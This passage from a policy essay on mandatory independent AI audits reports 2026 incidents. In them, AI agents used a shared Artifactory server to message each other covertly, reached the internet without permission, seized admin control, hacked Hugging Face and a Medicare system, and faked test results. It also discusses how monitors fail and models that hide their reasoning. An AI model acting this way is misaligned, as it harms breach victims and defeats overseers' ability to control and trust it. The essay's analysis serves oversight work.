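No outside auditor discovered any of these breaches. Hugging Face found the attack on itself, which led to the other two discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a wider review after the attack. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the earlier breaches might still be unnoticed in the logs. OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July did lead it to the stolen credentials, so it might have worked out the rest unaided, but Hugging Face had already gone public by then.

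Freedman and Hadfield say that the public knows about the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. This isn't quite true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face announced the attack first, but it is true of Anthropic. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet, yet it published within a week of finding the breaches. Its disclosure counts against the most pessimistic version of the competition argument, in which companies hide whatever they can.

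The public record can't show how many incidents companies bury. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

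Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. As far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

### What an auditor could have caught

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board to communicate with other agents, and saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory as administrators. They shut it down and blocked the routes they knew about,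 and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were out again a day later. OpenAI now admits that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation it arranged to the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore won't settle what went wrong in the weeks before.

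An audit of the finished product would not have helped. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents took over Artifactory. But most of the damage in July came from a different model, which was never going to be released to customers. This is probably the episode's strongest evidence that checks at release come too late.

A security audit might have done better. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a single Artifactory password, which the agents used to pass messages and gain more control. A competent auditor could have objected to the shared password without knowing anything about AI, though the unknown flaws in the software would have been much harder to find. An outsider with access to the incident records might also have questioned the 27 June decision to let the test continue. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both pledged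 to admit embedded evaluators, who could in principle do this. But the evaluator would have had to see the alarm within days, take it more seriously than the company's own responders did, and find a manager willing to stop the test, which was possible but would have taken some luck.

The Anthropic breaches look the easiest to prevent. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and an auditor could have tested that claim by trying to connect. Anthropic says checking the connections before the tests, watching the logs during them, or reading more of the transcripts could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely.

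However, an outside auditor helps only if the audit covers the faulty system. Two outside organisations were already involved, but neither had audited the test environment. Irregular had supplied it and knew no more about the open connection than Anthropic did. METR had tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring instead. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results in March. The breaches began the following month, in or through Irregular's environment.

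The Medicare breach would have been the hardest to foresee. An auditor could hardly have picked out that run in advance, because the agent had an ordinary research task and was supposed to use the internet. OpenAI later had to search billions of test and training runs to find cases of this kind. But an auditor examining OpenAI's procedures could have asked how often the company searched its logs for intrusions and how soon it would warn a victim. Frequent searches and prompt warnings might have spared Australia most of its 83-day wait. Even without an auditor, a law requiring developers to report such breaches within a few days would have eliminated most of the last 29 days.

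## How groups that disagree about risk came to ask for the same thing

In September 2026, AI safety organisations and consumer groups wrote jointly to the US Senate asking for mandatory independent audits of advanced AI. Three and a half years earlier, well-known safety and ethics advocates had quarrelled in public, although even then they shared several demands.

### The pause letter and the reply

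The quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had made the safety side widely known. The signatories feared a race to build digital minds that nobody, not even their makers, could understand or reliably control. They called for a six-month pause, during which labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause.

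As evidence of the danger, the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*. All four rejected the letter in a reply that the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), published on 31 March. They accused the signatories of spreading fear about imaginary machines while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and gathered power. They also blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

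| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Increasingly powerful systems that nobody can control | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power |
| Main remedy | A pause, then new regulators and safety rules | Regulation of what companies build and how they treat people |
| Disclosure | Label synthetic media; track powerful systems and large pools of computing power | Label synthetic media; disclose training data and model designs |
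| Who answers for harm | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products put out |
| Outside checks | Independent experts audit the safety rules; a wider system of audits and certificates | No explicit request |
| Who should decide | Not unelected technology leaders | Not technology leaders, nor academics who depend on their money; the people affected should have a say |

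According to the reply, the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. That is slightly unfair, because the signatories did ask whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, which is close to the reply's complaint about synthetic media. But they didn't mention the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose pictures are used to train it.

The groups disagreed more deeply about who is responsible when AI does harm. Gebru and her co-authors objected that talk of powerful digital minds makes the software seem responsible and excuses the people who build it. They also argued that society could do more than set the pace of the AI race, because companies were racing for profit and regulation could change what they did.

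The table shows overlap on labels for synthetic media, responsibility for harm, and distrust of company bosses, but not on third-party audits, which the reply didn't mention. Many others on the ethics side had already asked for audits, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had shown the year before.

The Future of Life Institute soon broadened its message. In October 2023 it joined the campaign group Encode Justice in asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

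### A common agenda

Arnold and Toner (2024), who both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the quarrel helped companies that wanted no regulation. They noted that a venture capitalist's manifesto had listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. Companies might well have won in Washington in 2024 even against a united opposition, but it is hard to see how the quarrel helped either group.

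Arnold and Toner proposed measures that each group could support for its own reasons. They don't always state each group's reasons separately, but most follow from what that group worries about.

They would start by strengthening the government's own staff through better pay, faster hiring and properly funded agencies. Without statisticians, an agency is unlikely to catch a discriminatory lending model, and without security engineers it can't judge a developer's claims about a dangerous model.

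Ethics and safety advocates also both want more funding for the science of measuring AI. In 2024 companies could choose to report the test results that made them look good, and red-teaming rarely produced numbers that anyone could reproduce. Ethics advocates need reliable measures to compare how two products treat the same people, while safety advocates need them to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the previous one.

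Third-party audits would then ensure that someone other than the developer runs the right tests properly. Ethics advocates want audits to expose patterns that a rejected applicant can't see from her own case, while safety advocates want a check on developers, who have a motive to interpret worrying results favorably. Arnold and Toner suggest that federal agencies require certificates from outside auditors for at least some of the AI they buy, which would give companies a reason to hire auditors. They also want an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit America's listed companies.

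Ethics and safety advocates give their two reasons most clearly when they call for a public register of incidents, backed by powers to investigate. The register would show where AI is hurting people now and might reveal faults that will recur in more powerful models. The breaches of summer 2026 strengthen the case, since some victims learned of them only from the developer, weeks or months later.

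Arnold and Toner would also require developers to disclose training data, internal test results and how they manage risk whenever their systems affect people's rights or safety. Ethics advocates could use this information to trace a bias to its source, and safety advocates would get earlier warning of dangerous abilities.

Finally, both groups want the law to specify who is liable when AI causes harm. Clear liability would help someone who has wrongly lost her benefits to claim compensation, and would give developers a reason to prevent accidents. It probably serves ethics advocates better than safety advocates, because a company that caused a catastrophe couldn't pay for the damage.

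### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Arnold and Toner's agenda is what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a measure and leave aside their reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed this approach for AI policy two years before the pause letter. They recommend it when a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks impossible to settle in time. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could adopt without agreeing on where rights come from.

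Suppose two legislators are considering a bill that would require outside tests of AI. One worries that AI could treat mortgage applicants unfairly, and the other that it could help someone engineer a virus. Both can support the bill without agreeing on which danger is greater, though they might never vote if they had to settle that first.

Stix and Maas use history to argue that a united field has more influence. They suggest that nanotechnology researchers lost political influence after a bitter public debate between two leading figures in 2003. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed standards for work on recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas chose these three cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases can't establish it. The biologists at Asilomar were also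 more like members of one profession than two rival movements. The argument still has some merit, since legislators can easily dismiss advocates who contradict each other.

Stix and Maas warn that the agreement may break suddenly when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase. Stix and Maas contrast a policy, such as a certification scheme that specifies safety tests, with the statement that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything. "Mandatory independent audits" falls between the two, because it makes a definite demand but doesn't specify what the auditor tests.

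Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the divide. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers avoid the argument, often by saying they just do technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, the groups share conferences or committees but divide the subject, so that one takes fairness, the other takes alignment, and nobody asks how the two relate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which the groups state openly what they can't agree on and work together on selected problems, for example by designing evaluations.

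Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend connecting the two fields' research problems first, and leave the harder task of reconciling communities and philosophies to others. Their survey of papers suggests this could work because both fields study how to explain a model's decisions. Ethics researchers mainly want explanations so that someone can be held accountable for a failure, and safety researchers want them to prevent the failure, but the same method could serve both. However, the survey covers only titles and abstracts, and it leaves out money and political outlook, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit may be the main causes of the conflict.

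### Why some refuse an alliance

Critics of an alliance think the safety side competes with them for attention and money, even when it asks for the same laws. Journalists who write about extinction have less time to cover welfare claimants, and foundations that fund work on it have less money for other causes. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Later in 2023, a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

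Some critics outside rich countries add that future victims get more sympathy than present ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* discusses the criticism that wealthy countries try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk, but questions why it should come first.

Companies can also exploit warnings about powerful AI for profit, whether or not the warnings are true, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*. A developer that warns its next model could be dangerous is also telling investors that the model will be powerful.

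Another objection is that safety institutions represent too few people. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reports on a Stanford workshop for researchers from both sides. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described how closely AI safety is tied to effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist movement. This shared outlook helped the field grow quickly, but it may shut out people who don't hold it. The report also noted that AI safety work mostly leaves out community advocacy groups. If people in such a field write the audit standards, those most affected by automated decisions may have no part in writing them.

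An ethics group that joins the alliance therefore risks lending its name to an agenda it doesn't control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept part of this argument. They acknowledge that confrontation may be more useful than their paper suggests when compromise would let companies pass off weak measures as ethics or safety.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Bristow and colleagues suggest testing disputed claims where possible, and the claim about distraction is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

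Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short summaries on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were, and how much they would matter.

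Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. But the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, and its margin of error makes a fall of much more than 0.2 points unlikely. Any distraction effect is therefore probably small.

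That is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about the critics' main worry. Participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate and a foundation which project to fund. The experiments also measured reactions straight after five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against a simple story about distracted individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To settle that, someone would have to track grants, staff and legislative time, and find out whether money for safety would otherwise have gone to ethics.

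### Who signed

The best example of joint action is the fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. About 140 organisations objected in a letter to the Senate dated 25 June, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (Demand Progress, 2025). They argued that under the bill a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being accountable to anyone, and that states would often lose the transparency they needed to enforce even ordinary laws against discrimination.

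The signatories' list of dangers ranged from biased health-care decisions and sexual deepfakes to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill, which makes them a clear example of what Stix and Maas described.

Congress dropped the moratorium before President Trump signed the bill in July, as Demand Progress noted in a follow-up letter. It is unclear how much the alliance contributed, because the opposition was much wider. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Encode AI alongside the Teamsters union. The committee's sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quotes the conservative Heritage Foundation, which wanted to protect state legislatures' powers.

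Demand Progress then organised two more letters. In one, more than 250 groups opposed a defence bill's ban on state laws (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*). Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced the other, which opposed a three-year freeze. The signatories its announcements named were mostly unions and consumer, environmental and children's groups, so these letters are weaker evidence of an alliance with the safety side.

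In a letter dated 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), twenty organisations and five individuals asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. The table compares some of the signatories with those of June 2025.

| Organisations | June 2025: keep state AI laws | September 2026: require audits |
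|---|---|---|
| DAIR, Data & Society, Center for Democracy and Technology, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Signed | Did not sign |
| Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight Project | Signed | Signed |
| Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | Signed |
| Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI | Did not sign | Signed |

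Only eight of the twenty organisations had signed in June 2025, even counting Demand Progress and Demand Progress Action as one. Most of the eight are consumer, children's or public-interest groups that belong to neither the ethics nor the safety camp. The best-known ethics organisations did not sign either letter alongside the best-known safety organisations.

The wording may explain some of this. In 2025 an organisation could sign without believing that AI might destroy humanity. The 2026 signatories began by declaring that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and they didn't mention discrimination. DAIR could hardly have signed that after the 2023 reply. Other groups may have been busy, or nobody may have asked them, so a missing signature doesn't prove opposition. But more of them might have signed a letter that called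 for audits with less explanation of why.

### Where agreement thins

A law that both groups supported could still disappoint one of them. If it required audits only of frontier models, a state agency could keep using an unaudited algorithm to cut disabled people's benefits. A law that covered only decisions about individuals would not require anyone to examine a model that breaks into computers during a test. Arnold and Toner's phrase "rights or safety" covers both cases, but a regulator with a fixed budget would still have to decide which to inspect first, so the argument about distraction would become an argument about inspectors' time.

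The groups also differ over who should set the criteria. The pause letter's signatories wanted labs and independent experts to write the rules, while the signatories of September 2026 wanted the government to do it. Gebru and her co-authors wanted the people affected to have a say, such as migrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, and people traumatized by filtering a model's outputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same difference in research, with affected people often involved in the work for ethics papers but almost never for safety papers.

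Safety advocates have a reasonable case for leaving some tests to experts. A claimant can tell an auditor how a benefits system fails, but very few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Experts can estimate that risk better than a public meeting could, though they have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should accept.

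## Those who think audits are the wrong demand

Some critics on the ethics side would rather ban harmful uses of AI than audit them, and some on the safety side would rather stop companies from building more powerful models. Many opponents in business and government accept outside checks but object to the law requiring them.

### Questions that audits leave out

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) is a well-known version of the ethics case. AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, published it soon after the European Union wrote audits into the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

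AI Now objected that audits are procedural. A law that requires them makes a company take steps such as testing or documenting a product, but the company can complete every step and carry on as before. A bright-line rule instead forbids the product or limits its use.

An auditor of interview software can compare how it scores men and women, and the vendor can adjust it until the scores match. Neither has to ask whether software should judge interviews at all. AI Now cites two critics of fairness research, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who think such work displaces a more basic question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

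Questions about bias also get narrower when auditors have to answer them with numbers. Testers mostly work in lab-like conditions, where they won't see a busy manager accept whatever the software recommends. They may also leave out people who are hard to count. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told a National Academies workshop that New York City's audits of hiring software omitted disability because it was too hard to measure.

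AI Now also argues that laws giving researchers access to company data work only if enough researchers have the time, money and skill to use it. If they don't, the harm stays hidden and the company has still met its obligation. It adds that asking affected communities to take part makes more work for people who already have the least. Companies can also obstruct researchers, as Meta did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

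Audits may even strengthen the companies they examine. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon all publicised internal tools for checking their systems, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team. AI Now thinks that large companies can treat audits as a cost of doing business, and that the appearance of oversight weakens the case for stricter rules. It also complains that audits rarely address market power.

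The best reply is that bans need evidence and inspectors too. Evidence about an algorithm helped the American Civil Liberties Union win its injunction against welfare cuts in Idaho, and a ban on a type of software would achieve little if nobody checked whether companies still used it. Other systems are worth repairing instead of banning. Hospitals have to choose which patients get extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues showed how a better score could make that choice fairer. Banning the score would have helped only if the hospitals had a better replacement.

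AI Now accepts some of this. It credits *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's investigation with building support for action, and it reserves the term "third-party audit" for work of this kind, where the auditor has no contract with the company. It also approves of inspections in which a regulator tests a company against a clear legal standard. When Australia's competition authority examined the algorithms of Trivago, a travel website, it was looking for a specific violation. Regulators can also question executives during such inspections. AI Now opposes a policy built around vague audits that companies commission for themselves.

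The claim that audits displace stronger measures is difficult to test, because nobody knows which bans legislatures would otherwise have passed. The industry prefers audits to bans, which is some reason to suspect the claim is right. In September 2026, when AI companies were offering to admit evaluators, AI Now Institute co-director Amba Kak asked for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job."

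### Audit-washing

Critics who want better audits rather than fewer worry most about audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how an inadequate audit gives people false assurance. A company could commission a test of one product for one kind of bias, receive an accurate report, and then advertise that it has had an independent AI audit. The advertisement might be true, but a customer could easily conclude that the audit had covered other harms too.

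*Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that without clear practices or standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a product has passed an audit, and that such claims may increase harm. Such an audit could be worse than none, because a customer who knows nobody has checked may be careful.

Vague laws make this easier. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which could cover almost anything. AI Now points out that this lets a company, or the auditor it hires, focus on the risks that threaten the company least. Deloitte, one of the big accounting firms, had already proposed using its own methods where there were no official ones. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing company ORCAA, said she would never agree to audit Facebook because its harms were too numerous and diffuse for any standard procedure.

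But these problems affect some audits more than others. An auditor can measure whether Facebook's housing advertisements reach black and white users at different rates, but not whether Facebook is good for society. The German Marshall Fund paper supports audits on the whole and lists questions a sound audit must answer. Raji and colleagues think lawmakers have neglected lessons from other fields about how to give outside auditors an effective role. If they are right, audit-washing is a reason to write stricter audit laws. But companies will lobby over the wording of those laws, and a legislature that wants a quick success may settle for vague wording.

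### Nobody knows how to make it safe

The safety critics object, more fundamentally, that no standard exists for judging an AI system more capable than the people checking it. An aircraft inspector can compare a wing with a standard because engineers understand how metal fails.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is an essay from inside ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the development of superintelligent AI. It argues that evaluations won't bring about safety in the way their supporters expect, that they shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, and that the organisations running them are less independent of those companies than they say.

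The burden of proof can determine whether a company may release a model. Suppose evaluators spend three weeks trying to make a model sabotage its developer's code, and fail. If the law allows release unless someone demonstrates a danger, the company can release the model. If the law instead forbids release until the company demonstrates safety, the evaluators' result does little to meet that requirement, because the model may have a dangerous tendency that they didn't trigger.

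People inside the industry have supplied some of the best evidence for this view. According to Forkast, a trade publication, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved the core problems of alignment and monitoring. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. Pachocki warned that newer models can perform well without writing it out, and are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Outside the labs, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results show much beyond the particular settings used.

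ControlAI would therefore put its effort elsewhere. The essay describes warnings about extinction from leading AI experts as more useful than technical results without context. When the group does cite technical results, it tends to use a Palisade report on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's finding that models may resort to blackmail, both of which come from tests. So the group objects less to testing than to a system that lets a company go ahead as long as the tests find nothing bad enough.

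Supporters of evaluation answer that a limit on AI would also need people to enforce it. A cap on the computing power used to train a model, for instance, would do little if nobody could check how much a developer had used. A reader who commented on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argued that lawmakers find it easier to pass binding rules when competent evaluators already exist, because the law then only has to force companies to work with them. Pachocki called for both voluntary slowdowns and compulsory safety standards that third-party auditors would enforce.

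The strength of this reply depends on whether a bad result can stop a model, and proposals differ on this. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which promotes outside verification, reports that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model that assessors consider an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. A strict enough rule might lead both sides to the same outcome. If developers had to prove that their most advanced models were safe and none could, honest auditors would in effect impose the pause that ControlAI wants. Critics fear that auditors under pressure would accept weaker proof and approve the models for release.

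### The case against making audits compulsory

Opponents of compulsory audits have the White House's support. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and his September agreement with them left outside audits voluntary. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that his administration's stated policy is technological dominance, and in December 2025 it issued an executive order to combat state AI regulation.

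Business groups made the case earlier. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022: "We believe it's premature to get into prescriptive regulation." He preferred voluntary frameworks like the one that NIST, the federal standards agency, was developing. NIST endorsed independent third-party audits when it published that framework a few months later, so the disagreement is mainly about whether audits should be mandatory.

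Hatheway objects that the voluntary approach leaves public safety to the discretion of a few executives. A company that admits auditors voluntarily can also stop, and it is most likely to do so when they are about to find something that would cost it a lot of money.

**Small firms.** Some of the largest developers now favour audits. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would place outside evaluators inside leading developers, and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Smaller competitors have reason to be wary, because a start-up might have to take engineers off its only product to prepare for an audit, while a company with thousands of staff can hire people to do it.

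One answer is to exempt small firms. From January 2028, Illinois will require audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This exemption deals with most of the objection for frontier AI, though a small developer could still build a dangerous model. Exempting small firms would work less well for discrimination, because a tiny vendor's hiring software can reject as many people as a large vendor's.

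The total cost of audits is hard to estimate because "audit" can mean anything from a day's work on a spreadsheet to months of work inside a developer. The European think tank interface cites an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030. It presents this as an opportunity, but much of an assurance firm's income is a cost to its clients. The figure also looks very high, and it covers a broader market than the audits discussed here.

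Once a developer publishes the weights of an open model, it can't stop others from stripping out the safeguards and releasing new versions, so an audit of the original may reveal little about the copies. Holding the original developer responsible for all of them might end open release altogether. But outsiders can inspect published weights without asking permission, which makes part of the audit easier. And because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, a check before release is arguably more important for an open model than for a closed one.

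**Secrets.** An auditor who examines a frontier developer properly will see information that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and every additional person with access adds some risk. interface proposes a protected environment for outside evaluation in which commercially sensitive details stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that credible audits need deep access under secure conditions. Secure conditions reduce the risk but don't remove it. A confidentiality agreement that protects a company's code might also keep an embarrassing finding from the public.

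**Premature standards.** If a state fixes its tests too early, companies could have to spend years passing bad ones. This objection has better support from the auditors themselves. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less reliable as testers move from a single model to several agents working together. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws on AI evaluators in September, one of them on standards for the organisations that employ them. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

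However, auditors don't need a mature science for every check. They can already find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether hundreds of research jobs share one password. The compliance audits in the Illinois law are closer to this kind of work. Such audits are the easiest to require today, but they are also the ones that some critics value least. Fathom wants verifiers to test the models themselves instead of confirming that developers do what they claim, and AI Now would probably see a compliance audit as the sort of procedure that companies absorb.

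Any audit that can stop a release can also delay one, and opponents fear that delays would make American companies fall behind China's. Evaluators who work inside a company during training could avoid some of the delay, because they wouldn't have to start from nothing just before launch. Audits might also help companies sell their products. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't yet cover catastrophic AI risks properly because they have no trusted outside assessment to rely on. But better audit design won't settle the disagreement over delay, because many safety advocates consider it a benefit. Anthropic's chief executive has himself asked for a slower pace.

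Governments also have options between requiring audits and leaving companies alone. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* records that the accounting firm PwC, in comments to a US government inquiry, suggested a law under which companies would either disclose their outside assurance or say that they had none. PwC sells assurance, so it would profit from such a law, but the rule would cost a small firm very little, and customers could see which products no outsider had checked.

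### Which objections better audits could answer

| Objection | Is it against audits as such? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some systems shouldn't exist | Yes, where an audit is the only control | A system can pass every test and still be wrong to use |
| Audits ask narrow technical questions | Mostly no | Auditors can also study how people use a system and how it affects them |
| The public carries the burden | No | The law can make companies pay and protect outside researchers |
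| Audit-washing | No | Clear criteria and published findings make it harder |
| Nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe | Yes, for as long as that is true | More access doesn't supply the missing science |
| Companies escape the burden of proof | No | The law can forbid release until the developer proves its case |
| Small firms can't afford audits | No | The law can exempt them or ask less of them |
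| Secrets may leak | Partly | Secure access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it |
| Standards are premature | Partly | It applies to tests of safety more than to checks of conduct |
| Audits slow development | Yes, if they can stop a release | A check with no power to delay anything would be weak |

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which shares many of AI Now's concerns about discrimination, has focused on the objections that better design could answer. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff miss. But it says that people still disagree about what the main risks are, and that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want them to.

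A companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes three ways a badly designed assessment system could fail. Assessors could overlook the most important causes of risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The system could also protect companies more than the public, for example if a company used its certificate as a defence in court. The centre's example of bad design is New York City's hiring law, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

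According to Broadband Breakfast, the centre also warns about capture, in which the industry gains control over its overseers, and about "regulatory moats", rules that shield big companies from smaller competitors. It is concerned that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. That concern applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's supporters and opponents.

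Miranda Bogen, who directs the centre's AI Governance Lab, had set out what effective oversight requires in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025). Her conditions are easier to see with the interview software:

- **A clear goal.** The law should say whether the audit is meant to protect applicants from discrimination, test whether the scores predict anything, or both.
- **The right mix of methods.** A comparison of scores could find a gap between groups, while open-ended testing might reveal that the software misreads people who stammer.
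- **Specific measures.** Without them, Bogen warns, companies can practise "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous and ignores the real risks.
- **Money for independent oversight.** Otherwise the checks will depend on whoever is willing to pay.
- **Feedback from development through to use.** If rejected applicants report a problem, the people who build the next version need to hear of it.

None of these conditions forces a company to act on what an assessor finds. Bogen told The Deep View in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A regulator's power to order the vendor to fix or withdraw the interview software would be one such tool.

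## What an audit would check

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications. The vendor built it on a general-purpose language model rented from a frontier developer. An auditor who agreed to check "the AI" could examine at least five things, and could find nothing wrong with one while another was doing harm.

An auditor would check the training data. If the vendor adjusted the model using an engineering firm's past hiring decisions, and the firm had hired very few women, the auditor could see the problem before anyone ran the software. But clean data don't guarantee a fair model, so the auditor might also test the model itself, for example by submitting the same application under different names.

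The product includes the vendor's instructions, filters and other software as well as the model. The vendor might instruct the model to prefer candidates with unbroken careers, which would disadvantage people who had stopped work to look after children, even if the model itself had no fault.

The effect also depends on how the employer uses the score. One firm might use it to decide which applications to read first, while another might reject everyone who scores below 70 without reading their applications. Finally, an auditor could examine the vendor's or developer's internal controls, such as who approved the release and what happens to complaints. Bad controls are a reason to distrust the company's own test results, though good ones don't prove that the software works.

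### Three layers

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) groups most of this into three layers. Governance audits examine the organisation that designs and distributes a language model. Model audits examine the model's technical properties after its initial training, and application audits examine the products that companies build on it. Each layer has an older equivalent, since IT auditors already assessed how suppliers develop software, computer scientists tested models, and product testers certified consumer goods.

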